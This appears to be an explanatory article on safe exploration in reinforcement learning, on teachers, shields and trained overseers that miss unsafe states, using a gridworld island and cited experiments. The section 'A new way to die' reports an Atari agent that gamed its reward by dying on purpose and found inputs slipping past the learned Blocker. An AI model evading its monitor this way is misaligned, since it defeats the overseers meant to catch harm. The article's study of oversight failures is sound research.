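# Safe exploration when the teacher does not know every unsafe state

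## Why a learner needs a safety teacher, and what the teacher can fail to know

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without causing serious harm. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, observes the result, receives a numerical score and gradually learns to score well. The agent has to try actions it does not yet understand, and outside a simulator some of those actions break equipment or hurt people. Many designs therefore give the agent, or *student*, a *teacher*, a person or program that supplies knowledge of danger. But the teacher may not know every unsafe state, and a student that relies on it may enter one the teacher missed.

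### Learning on a small island

In the map below, a robot starts at S on an island and its goal is G. Dots are dry land and waves are sea. The map is a smaller variant of the island navigation task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments for learning agents.

```
     1  2  3  4  5  6
A    ~  ~  ~  ~  ~  ~
B    ~  S  .  .  .  ~
C    ~  .  .  .  .  ~
D    ~  .  .  .  G  ~
E    ~  ~  ~  ~  ~  ~
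```

The *state* is the square the robot stands on. The robot's *actions* are the moves north, south, east and west. Each action earns a numerical *reward*, say −1 for every move, plus 20 for reaching G. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "east to column 5, then south". That policy takes five moves and collects 15 points, the most possible. The robot is not waterproof, so entering the sea destroys it.

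At first the student knows none of this, so it has to *explore* by taking actions whose results it cannot predict. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, follows the best policy found so far but picks a random action some small fraction ε of the time. Two of the four moves from S go into the sea, so a robot that starts out moving at random drowns on its first move half the time, and even a well-trained one with ε at 0.1 drowns on 5% of its visits to S. Fourteen different moves lead from land into water, and a student that learns about each move separately has to drown fourteen times to learn them all. These failures do no harm in a simulator, but they are expensive with real robots.

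In safe exploration, the student must avoid unsafe states during training as well as after it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adds up the student's shortfall in reward over all training episodes (an episode is one run from the start) and tolerates a poor run early on, but it requires the safety condition to hold in every episode. Under that condition, the expected cost of an episode must stay within a budget, which is softer than "never touch the water". Other researchers require only that the agent can probably get back to a safe state. The strictest version forbids certain states from the first move of training, and from here on *unsafe state* means a state forbidden in this way.

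### Heaven or Hell

Even a very careful learner can't stay safe alone, because it may have no evidence about which actions are dangerous. Suppose the robot is on S for the first time and has never gone north or south. One of these moves drowns it and the other is harmless, but it has no experience to tell it which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the pure form of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Hell is a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never get back to good outcomes.

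*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) gives an early example of a first action that can permanently forfeit all reward. There are two possible worlds and two actions, 0 and 1. In world 0, an agent whose first action is 0 gets a reward of 1 on each of T steps, and an agent whose first action is 1 gets nothing. World 1 is the reverse. Before its first action the agent has seen nothing, so it cannot behave differently in the two worlds. If it picks action 0 with probability p, its expected total reward is pT in world 0 and (1 − p)T in world 1. These add up to T, so in at least one world it can expect no more than T/2, while an agent that knew its world would collect T. Tossing a coin gives the best worst-case expected reward, but the agent still gets nothing half the time. More intelligence or patience would not help, because the agent can learn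 which world it is in only by taking an action that may already have forfeited all its reward.

Real dangers often have recognizable features, but a learner needs prior knowledge to recognize them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book. A little prior knowledge is enough to tell which is safer, but that knowledge came from somewhere other than trying out tigers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) concludes more generally that a student exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label it bad, so in high-risk environments it cannot avoid every such state without outside knowledge.

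Agents that explore thoroughly face a worse problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents guaranteed, in any computable environment, to eventually do as well as possible from wherever they then are. Inside a trap, even the best possible performance may be poor. Such an agent can never permanently stop trying any course of action, because some computable environment matches the real one so far and gives maximal reward forever after one more try. Suppose some course of action stays available and destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time. The chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. So with probability 1 the agent is either destroyed or becomes "incapacitated", meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its destruction. The proof assumes that the real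 environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever.

Theorists avoid these results by adding assumptions. Most assume that the agent can recover from every error, for instance because someone resets it periodically. Plaut and colleagues argue that this assumption doesn't fit car crashes well. Others give the agent prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a policy that is already safe. A few let the agent ask for help, which can make it possible to prove that the agent performs nearly as well as its helper.

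Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, tried to do without the helper. On each round their agent either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or commits to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. Similar inputs bring similar rewards, and committing earns a positive reward on at least one familiar input. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can learn, and its average shortfall goes to zero. If every input lies far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee this, because a world where committing is always beneficial and a world where it is ruinous look identical until the agent commits. This is Heaven or Hell again, with the added option to abstain. Arguably the agent still had a teacher, since somebody told it that abstaining is safe, that similar inputs bring similar rewards, and which input is familiar.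 Some machines also have no safe way of doing nothing. Amodei and colleagues note, for example, that suddenly stopping is far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

### What a teacher can do

A teacher may be a human or a simple controller, and García and Fernández note that it need not be an expert at the task. (How the teacher came by its own knowledge safely is a further problem.)

The teacher can intervene when the student heads for the water, either by blocking the move or by picking the robot up and putting it back on S. A teacher that watches and blocks is an *overseer*. The student doesn't need to understand danger for this to work, but the overseer has to keep watching and recognise danger before the student moves. In the human-led systems that García and Fernández surveyed, teachers stepped in when they felt it necessary and had no rule for choosing the best moment.

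A *mentor* shows the student what it would do, or acts in its place. For example, someone steers the robot down the west side of the island and along the south shore, and the student copies. The mentor never has to state what is dangerous, or even know. Cohen and colleagues expect that in complex environments a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even though it couldn't recognise them as dangerous. The weakness of this approach is that the mentor's examples may not cover every state the student reaches, so a student that wanders onto C4 has no example to follow there.

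A teacher can also label states. In the *AI Safety Gridworlds* task, the robot receives its distance in squares from the nearest water with every observation. In experiments reported in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, was given this distance and learned to assign low values to squares near the water and high values to squares further away. It explored efficiently and reached an optimal policy. The paper points out that learners do not usually get this information and have to infer the danger. Even when they do get it, the distance is exact for water but tells them nothing about other hazards.

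### Four gaps in a teacher's knowledge

Take a fresh copy of the island for each of these.

The teacher's list includes all eighteen water squares but not the old well at C4, because nobody thought of wells. C4 is an *unmarked unsafe state*, one that the teacher does not recognise as unsafe. Amodei and colleagues described the general case in 2016. They noted that a designer can program a robot helicopter to gain height whenever it comes too near the ground, and that such a rule works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designer knows all of them. But they thought it unlikely that anyone could write down every possible failure for an agent running a power grid.

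A teacher may also know about a hazard and misplace its edge. Suppose the sea has swallowed B4 and B5 since someone drew the teacher's map. "East to column 5, then south" was a perfect policy on the old island and now drowns the robot on its second move. *AI Safety Gridworlds* has a lava world that sets students a similar test: after training, the bridge over the lava shifts by one square. Small errors of this kind sit right beside hazards the teacher already knows, so a safety margin helps. It can be a costly fix. Banning every land square that touches the sea leaves the robot two squares out of twelve, C3 and C4, with neither the start nor the goal among them. (C4 is where the well was.)

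Now suppose there is a live cable under the sand at D3. The teacher knows that electricity destroys robots and would stop the student if it could see the cable. But it watches through an overhead camera, and D3 looks the same as D2, so any rule it applies to the image must allow both squares or forbid both. Like the student in the Heaven or Hell problem, the teacher faces two options it cannot tell apart. García and Fernández mention that teacher and student may sense the world differently, as a human's eyes and a robot's camera do. The student may also sense something the teacher can't. For example, a robot with a metal detector could detect the cable.

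Finally, let C5 be wet clay that slopes towards the sea. Standing on it does no harm, but whatever the robot tries next, it slides into C6. A better camera would not help a teacher who can see the clay but does not know that the robot will slide on it. If the teacher marks only water as unsafe, the robot can still enter C5, and an overseer that waits to block the last step is too late, because all four actions lead to C6. Often the case is milder and some action still leads to safety. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (2024) deals with these milder cases, where a grid state is harmless in itself but a random or badly chosen move from it can lead to harm. Its method trains a model in advance to detect such states, and the student switches to a safe policy when it meets one. The agent explores freely during that earlier training,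 so someone has to provide a place where mistakes do little harm.

### Listing dangers or listing safe ground

A teacher that works from a list also has to decide whether the student may enter squares that are not on it. When the teacher's knowledge is complete and correct, a list of unsafe squares and a list of safe ones carry the same information. But when that knowledge has gaps, the student treats an unlisted square as permitted if the list names unsafe squares, and as forbidden if it names safe ones.

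Under the danger list, all twelve land squares are open, including the well at C4, so a student that explores thoroughly falls in. Suppose the teacher instead lists only the squares it has walked on itself (B2, C2, D2, D3, D4 and D5), and the student may enter only those. The student then avoids the well, even though the teacher still doesn't know about it, but it also never visits five harmless squares. On this island the student can still reach the goal, because the six listed squares happen to contain a five-move route. If the teacher had forgotten D4, the student could never have reached it. Computer security has a similar old rule, which is to refuse whatever nobody has explicitly allowed.

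The safe list protects against omissions but not against wrong entries. A teacher in rubber boots can cross the cable at D3 unharmed and list the square in good faith. A teacher may also list B4 because their map is outdated, or C5 because they don't know about clay. *Guardian* (2025) uses an external rule g(s, a) that equals 1 if action a is permissible in state s, and the student may choose only among permissible actions. Whoever writes g must still decide its value in cases they know nothing about, and how cautious the design is depends on that decision.

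Designers who start a student somewhere safe usually want it to explore further. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting a quadcopter experiment freely while it is high enough for someone to rescue it. A decade later, Wendl and colleagues developed a method in which the student checks its own actions, and tested it in simulation and on real hardware. The student starts with a conservative policy. Before each new action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then returning to the conservative policy. If the total is within the safety budget, it takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the conservative policy. Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps every training episode within budget with high probability, provided that the conservative policy is safe and the true environment is one the student considers plausible. The budget counts only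 the costs in the designers' cost function, so the checks would not detect a well to which the designers assigned no cost.

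## A teacher that resets the student before it reaches danger

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) introduces CISR, a training method in which a teacher watches for certain states and, when the student enters one, moves it somewhere safer and lets it carry on. The method is based on the idea that someone can teach a child to ride a bicycle without being a good cyclist, as long as they can tell when the child is about to fall and catch them in time. The teacher also decides when to change the kind of help it gives, as a parent swaps training wheels for knee pads. It doesn't need to know how to do the task, but it must step in at the right places, so gaps in its knowledge of danger matter a great deal.

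### Trigger states, resets and tolerances

The method starts from a *constrained Markov decision process*, a standard description of a task with a safety limit. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r, and a set D of unsafe states. Entering an unsafe state ends the episode. The student looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

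E[visits to D per episode] ≤ κ,

where E means the average over many episodes and κ is the tolerance. Since an episode can contain at most one such visit, the left side is simply the chance that an episode ends in an unsafe state.

The teacher has a fixed set of interventions, which Turchetta and colleagues take as given. Each intervention is a pair ⟨Dᵢ, Tᵢ⟩, where Dᵢ is a set of trigger states and Tᵢ is a *reset distribution*. When the student enters a state in Dᵢ, the teacher moves it to a state outside Dᵢ, drawn from Tᵢ. In states that trigger no intervention, the environment behaves as usual.

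A rescue costs the student no reward, so the student could come to depend on the teacher. CISR therefore sets two limits while intervention i is in force:

E[visits to D] ≤ κᵢ and E[visits to Dᵢ] ≤ τᵢ.

When the student exceeds a limit, the learning algorithm raises a penalty until the student is back within it, so each reset also mildly discourages the behavior that led to it. The teacher never has to tell the student which states trigger a reset.

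### Two propositions

Proposition 1 is about what happens once the teacher has gone. Write M for the original task, Mᵢ for the task with intervention i, and Π(M) for the set of policies that keep within M's safety limit. Then

if τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ, then Π(Mᵢ) ⊆ Π(M).

If the limits during training add up to no more than the original tolerance, any policy that respects them is also safe enough without the teacher. The proof splits episodes by whether they touch a trigger state. Episodes that never do so run the same way with or without a teacher, and κᵢ limits how often they end in D. The other episodes also run the same way until they first touch a trigger state. Without the teacher, they can then reach at most one unsafe state, so they add at most τᵢ to the chance of failure. The total is therefore at most τᵢ + κᵢ. The guarantee is only as strong as these limits. With τᵢ = 0.1 and κᵢ = 0, it allows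 the unsupervised student to fail in up to one episode in ten.

Proposition 2 covers the training itself. It has two conditions:

1. D ⊆ Dᵢ, so every unsafe state is a trigger state.
2. P(s′|s, a) = 0 for every s′ in D, every s outside Dᵢ and every action a, so no single action leads from an untriggered state into an unsafe one.

If both conditions hold, the student never enters an unsafe state during training, whatever policy it tries, because the trigger states "blanket" the unsafe ones. By the second condition, the student cannot reach D in one step from outside the blanket. If the student enters the blanket, the teacher moves it to a state outside Dᵢ, which by the first condition is also outside D.

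Turchetta and colleagues say that the teacher need not know how the environment works, because someone else supplies the interventions. They concede that whoever designs the interventions may need approximate, local knowledge of it. In the reviews that the NeurIPS conference (2020) published with the paper, one anonymous reviewer asked how a teacher or designer could find a set that blankets D without knowing what actions lead to. The paper has no general answer. It assumes that such a set is available and cites systems such as aircraft stall prevention as evidence that good ones exist.

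### One unsafe state missing from the list

Turchetta and colleagues do not work through the case of a hazard the designer did not anticipate. The analysis below applies their definitions to that case but is not their result.

Go back to the small island, with a teacher that knows all eighteen water squares but not the well at C4. To blanket the sea, it has to make triggers of every land square that touches it, which leaves only C3 and C4 as places for a rescue to end. A teacher that picks evenly between the two drops the robot into the well half the time. The reset distribution obeys its definition throughout, since C4 is not a trigger state. What has failed is the first condition of Proposition 2, D ⊆ Dᵢ, which was the only thing keeping resets out of D. (If the teacher had known about the well, C3 would have had to be a trigger too, and there would have been nowhere left to put the robot.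 CISR needs a bigger island.)

On a bigger island, the teacher can reset the student to squares that someone has checked. But the student can still walk into the well on its own, because the squares around the well are not triggers either. The second condition therefore also fails. If the well is close to the shore, though, triggers meant for the sea could happen to cover the squares around it.

Proposition 1 still holds, but nobody can enforce its premise. The limit κᵢ applies to visits to D, which includes the well even if it is missing from the teacher's list of unsafe states. The teacher counts only visits to states on that list, so a student could fall into the well in every episode and the count would stay at zero.

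The reward may not discourage it either. In one of Turchetta and colleagues' test environments, reaching the goal gives a reward of 6 and every other step gives a penalty of 0.01, including a step into danger, because they rely on the constraint to keep the student away. A student that has not yet found the goal would lose nothing by falling into an uncounted hole, and would even avoid the penalties for the remaining steps.

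Small chances add up over a long training run. Suppose the student enters the well with probability 0.001 per episode, independently each time. The chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 episodes is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. It is under 10% after 100 episodes and over 99% after 5,000. To keep the total risk over 1,000 episodes at 1%, the chance per episode would have to be about one in 100,000. A real student's chance would change as it learns, in either direction, depending on whether its favourite route runs past the well.

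The same arithmetic applies to hazards that the teacher does count. A policy that exactly meets a tolerance of κ = 0.001 still has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 episodes. If the student must never enter the unsafe states, κ has to be zero.

### A teacher that learns from one student to the next

If every intervention is safe, the choice between them affects only how fast and how well the student learns. In CISR, the teacher learns to make this choice. It trains a student under a sequence of interventions, called a *curriculum*, and scores the student's final policy. It then adjusts the rule that produced the curriculum and starts again with a new student.

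In the experiments, the rule lists the interventions in order and moves to the next one when the student's average return has risen above one threshold and its rate of constraint violations has fallen below another. A rule with K switches has 3K + 1 adjustable numbers, so there are seven for the first environment below and four for the second. The teacher tunes these numbers by Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial using a statistical estimate of how good the untried settings are.

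*Frozen Lake* is a slippery 10 × 10 grid with holes in the ice. The student moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and slips to either side 10% of the time each. Turchetta and colleagues gave the teacher three interventions. Two "soft resets" put the student back where it was one step earlier, with triggers at a distance of one or two tiles from a hole. A "hard reset" uses the one-tile triggers and sends the student back to the start. The teacher tuned its rule on 30 students, and each curriculum then trained ten new ones. These are the averages over three repetitions of the whole procedure:

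| Curriculum | Final success | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset, one tile | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset, two tiles | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0.0% | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,075.6 |

The hard reset kept students so close to the start that they never found the goal. Soft resets let them find it but also let them ignore mistakes that would be fatal later. The optimised curriculum began with a soft reset and then switched to the hard reset. Its students did better than those that had trained without a teacher and fallen through the ice thousands of times.

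Proposition 2 predicts the column of zeros. A student moves one tile at a time, so a one-tile margin around every hole is a complete blanket. The designers could draw this margin because their map showed every hole, so the result provides no evidence about a teacher with an incomplete map.

Marvin Sextro and Jonas Loos repeated the experiment in *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction* and also found no training failures under any teacher, compared with 3,672.6 without one. But the learned curriculum reached only 74.3% success, while a fixed rule that always sent the student six steps back reached 92.1%. The fixed rule also involved some tuning, since they picked six after trying every number from one to nine. On a larger map, placing triggers two tiles from every hole made the task impossible, because the student had to pass closer than that to reach the goal. Sextro and Loos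 found it easier to define safe resets than suitable trigger states, and expected choosing trigger states to become a problem in complex or partly hidden environments.

### Lunar Lander and the three orders of magnitude

The second environment, *Lunar Lander*, is harder for the teacher to cover with interventions. The student steers a spacecraft onto a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground that changes in every episode. It knows its coordinates but not its distance from the ground, so the pad is the only place where it can land safely. Over the pad, the teacher steps in when the craft's vertical speed or tilt exceeds a limit that gets stricter near the ground. Elsewhere, it steps in when the craft drops below a funnel-shaped boundary around the pad. After a rescue, the craft is upright and motionless.

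The two interventions differ in the slope of the funnel. A craft that is 0.1 units beyond the edge of the pad sets off the *Narrow* intervention at any height below 2, and the *Wide* one only below 0.05. Since the whole map is 2 units across, Narrow more or less confines the student to the column of space above the pad. Turchetta and colleagues also tested the curriculum on two kinds of student for which the teacher had not optimised it, one with noisy position sensors and one with a smaller neural network. Each cell shows final success, then the average number of training failures per student:

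| Curriculum | Standard student | Noisy sensors | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 88.4% / 1.6 | 86.7% / 2.95 | 92.2% / 2.2 |
| Narrow | 72.4% / 1.0 | 65.1% / 1.2 | 83.3% / 1.3 |
| Wide | 81.4% / 3.4 | 75.1% / 4.05 | 67.4% / 4.0 |
| No teacher | 90.1% / 1,228.8 | 85.5% / 1,651.9 | 92.4% / 1,368.1 |

Narrow led to the fewest failures but produced weak pilots, because its students never experienced much of the space. Wide was closer to the real task but slower to learn from. The optimised curriculum started with Narrow and switched to Wide, and its students performed about as well as those who had trained alone. They were still not safe pilots. The standard student's final policy failed on 10.5% of its unsupervised landings, compared with 7.9% for students trained without a teacher.

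This experiment is the basis for the paper's remark that CISR improves training safety by "three orders of magnitude" even when the assumption of a complete blanket fails. The ratio of 1,228.8 to 1.6 is 768, so the remark rounds up a little. No intervention reached zero failures, so the triggers must have missed some paths to failure. One possible reason is that the trigger rule ignores sideways speed and spin, so a craft spinning fast over the pad might look acceptable at one moment and be beyond rescue soon after.

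The result is encouraging for a teacher with imperfect knowledge, but it covers only one kind of imperfection. The designers knew both ways to fail, crashing and leaving the map, and built triggers around them. The triggers caught nearly every approach to these dangers, and the failure rate dropped by a factor of 768. A hazard that nobody had thought of would have had no triggers around it, and nothing in the experiment suggests that failures from it would have become less frequent.

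Training the teacher can also cause crashes. In Lunar Lander, the teacher tried fourteen curricula on ten students each, so 140 students trained before the evaluation began. If they crashed about as often as students under Narrow or Wide, they had between 140 and 480 crashes, which the table leaves out. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that the evaluation did not include these students. The paper's reply to this sort of concern is that a curriculum can transfer, for example from a simulator to physical machines. The results with noisy sensors and smaller networks give this some support.

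### Choosing safer tasks instead of rescuing the student

Later researchers tried to avoid relying on many earlier students. *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) has each agent practise in safer settings first and adapts the curriculum to that agent's performance. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) also removes the resets, and its program only chooses which task the student attempts next.

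Koprulu and colleagues' tests include a maze with a hazardous area between the start and the target goals. Each task specifies where the goal is and how close the student must get to it. Ordinary curriculum programs move the goal step by step from easy places towards the target ones, and one leading method moved it straight through the hazardous area, where the student could earn reward only by accepting harm. Koprulu and colleagues' method first favours tasks with low cost (the measure of harm), then tasks that also have high reward. Finally, it moves towards the target tasks, using only those where the expected reward is above one threshold and the expected cost is below another.

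In the maze and two simulated robot tasks, the final policies from Koprulu and colleagues' method reached zero cost and the highest success rates. Among the methods that achieved both, theirs also had the lowest total excess cost during training. Some excess cost remained, and they do not guarantee any limit on it. If the initial tasks are unsafe, the method may need several rounds to find safe ones.

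As with Wendl and colleagues' safety budget, the cost signal has to be right, or the program may send the student towards a well that has no cost assigned to it. The method in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) also needs a correct cost signal. It starts with a strict budget for accumulated cost and loosens the budget while the student stays far below it.

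### Shields that estimate the odds

A *shield* is an automatic overseer, a program that blocks actions that would make it too hard to stay safe afterwards. Designers usually compute it from a full model of the environment. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives strict guarantees when the safety-relevant part of the model is known. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with only the possible transitions between states, not their probabilities.

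As the student explores, the program counts transitions and estimates a range for each transition's probability. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the designer tolerates 20%. A cautious shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. The default shield is cautious and allows an action if, even in the worst case, the student could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. When no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. The program recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes, and the ranges shrink as data come in.

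A cautious shield can block unfamiliar actions as well as dangerous ones, which keeps the student from collecting the data needed to tell them apart. Brorholt and colleagues address this by having the student ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones. They deliberately accept some unsafe steps in training this way. When they confined the random steps to allowed actions, students in two of the five test environments missed better routes.

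In most of the environments, students had about as many training violations as they did under a shield computed from the true probabilities, but the safety of the final policies varied. In a task where the student flies near a gravity well, the trained policy reached an unsafe state in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and 3.9% with the adaptive one. In an aircraft task, the figure with the shield was 8.3%, partly because the student had settled on a familiar route that looked safer than less explored ones. In a third task, the student chooses between a safe road and a risky one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the student take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes reached an unsafe state. With a lookahead of 100 steps, none did.

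The designer must still correctly specify the set of safe states and the graph of possible transitions. If the set wrongly includes C4, the shield won't prevent the robot from falling into the well, even if it learns the exact probability of a fall. Every move from the wet clay at C5 slides the robot into the sea. If the graph has no arrow from C5 to the water, the program's worst case omits that slide.

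Experience alone cannot supply a complete graph because, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, no number of samples proves that a transition is impossible. After 1,000 moves without a slide, a one-sided 95% confidence bound still allows a slide probability of about 0.3%. The usual workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1%, then 1,000 moves without a slide are strong evidence that slides cannot happen. But somebody must also know this minimum in advance, and rare hazards are the most likely to fall below it.

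### Exploring only where someone has already been safe

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) starts from a safe region rather than a list of dangers. It requires that the student visit no unsafe state during training, so the student gathers experience only through a *behaviour policy* that is supposed to stay inside that region. This policy can come from a hand-written controller or a record of past safe behaviour. It doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to be random enough to try different actions.

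The student then learns a value Q(s, a) for each action and state, and a penalty discourages it from straying far from the behaviour policy. Its final policy chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

b(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where b is the behaviour policy with a little extra randomness mixed in, and λ sets how strongly the student sticks to it.

On a 16-square version of Frozen Lake, the student outperformed the policy that had gathered its data, without having visited a hole. It also did well at balancing a pole on a cart in most settings. It did worse in a task with continuous actions when the behaviour policy imitated recorded data poorly.

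Here the region must be correct, and the behaviour policy must stay inside it. Lim and colleagues call the second assumption "primarily conceptual" because it is trivial to meet in some environments and hard in others. In practice, they allow a small chance of unsafe visits. As with the list of safe squares on the island, wrongly including the well is harmful, though leaving it out is not.

The final policy raises a separate problem, because the student has no experience of what lies outside the region. In the Frozen Lake test, the values of actions leading into holes stayed at their initial value of zero. That is harmless as long as safe actions have positive values. But suppose that each move is penalised and the goal is far away, so the one action the behaviour policy takes in some state has a value of −3. With four actions, λ = 1 and 10% extra randomness in b, the formula gives the three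 untried actions a combined probability of about 62%, and one of them may lead into the well.

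## A human overseer and the classifier trained to replace them

In CISR, somebody has to choose the trigger states before training starts. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) instead had a person watch the student and block any action that looked catastrophic. A program learned from these decisions and later took over the blocking. The overseer did not have to list or define dangers in advance. An action counted as catastrophic if the overseer would not accept it under any circumstances, even at the start of training.

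### Four and a half hours of Atari

Saunders and colleagues call the scheme human intervention reinforcement learning, or HIRL. At every step the overseer sees the state s and the action a that the student is about to take. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends the game a safe one instead, and the student gets a penalty in place of its reward. The computer stores every pair (s, a) with a label for whether the overseer blocked it.

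These labels train the *Blocker*, a neural network that takes a game image and a proposed action and scores how likely the person would be to block the action. The Blocker stops every action that scores above a threshold. Letting a catastrophe through is worse than blocking a safe move, so the threshold can start very low and rise until the student is able to learn the game. When the Blocker does well on labels held back from its training, it permanently replaces the person as the student's overseer.

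Two of the researchers acted as overseers, for about 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so they had to choose some:

- In *Pong*, a table-tennis game, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen.
- In *Space Invaders*, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
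- In *Road Runner*, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not lose a life on the first level.

Students without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Students trained under HIRL caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL cut the rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001, but at that rate a student would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

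The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by students it had never overseen. These students had different designs, and the researchers had previously rewarded one of them for entering the zone.

Unlike CISR's teacher, the Blocker has to remain in place after training ends. Saunders and colleagues also trained students that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them, and these students never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. At least in Pong, the reason seems to be catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. A student that had mastered the game under the Blocker still attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes, and its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped when the researchers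 switched off its learning and made it always choose its most probable action.

### A new way to die

The Road Runner figure of 0.0001 comes from an improved Blocker. With an earlier version, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the rate climbed almost to that of a student with no overseer.

Losing a life at the right moment sent the student back to repeat part of the first level. It could collect more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master, so it had an incentive to die. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the student kept trying variations and eventually found one in a part of the screen that looked unlike the labelled examples. The Blocker failed to stop it, so the student earned the extra points and learned to do it again.

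Saunders and colleagues describe the student's learning as a random search for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Even if the student has no model of the Blocker, ordinary learning will tend to find and repeat any Blocker mistake that leads to extra reward. A low error rate on typical play is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the student doesn't stick to typical play.

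To repair the Blocker, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in its 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. It is a little odd that this worked so well, since they did not add examples of the new death. Perhaps the wrong labels had been part of the problem. The researchers only knew to look because the student had already died many times, which would have been too late outside a game.

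### Why rare hazards are expensive to teach

The person's time depends on how many observations they have to label. If each label takes t seconds and the training set has N observations, the cost is C = t × N. But most observations are safe, and the Blocker needs some number of catastrophes to learn from, say K. If one observation in ρ is a catastrophe, the person has to go through N = ρ × K observations to collect them, so

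C = t × ρ × K,

or time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed. For Pong, the numbers were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s ≈ 4.4 hours.

The ratio of 166 was so low because an untrained student heads for the forbidden zone all the time. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and the ratio rose to around 100,000. If the overseer had started with a student that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

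0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 110 days,

without breaks, to teach that a paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen.

In 4.4 hours, a person can label about 20,000 observations. If a hazard appears once in 100,000 observations, they will see 0.2 examples of it on average, and if the events are independent, there is an 82% chance that they see none. So the rarer a hazard is, the less the overseer can teach the classifier about it, however harmful it is and however well they would have recognised it.

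Oversight can make this worse, since each block comes with a penalty that teaches the student to keep away, and then the person has less to label. Saunders and colleagues suggest using students that seek out catastrophes early on, while someone is there to block them. That would lower ρ, but only for hazards the student can find quickly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, they estimated that a student of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Watching all of them would take a person at least a year. (In the three games they did use, the catastrophes can all happen right at the start.)

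### Unseen, mislabelled or unrecognised

A Blocker can let a student into danger for several reasons, which need different remedies. As an example, we can return to the small island with the old well at C4 and put a person in charge of the robot for an afternoon.

If the robot never goes near C4 that afternoon, the person never labels a move into the well, and what the Blocker does there later depends on what the well resembles. It might block the move because a dark hole looks like dark water, or it might not. More watching would help, but it would take more of the person's time, in the amount given by the formula.

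The person may also fail to block the robot when it heads for C4 in full view. If they were just slow, an audit can find the mistake, and correct labels from similar moments may outweigh it in training. But if they don't know that the boards over C4 are rotten, every label they give for that square will be wrong in the same way, and a Blocker that imitates them perfectly will let the robot in. The usual test on held-back labels would not reveal the problem, because the same person supplied those labels. The person would learn about the well if a robot fell in, but that robot would be lost, and some damage is much harder to notice than a fall.

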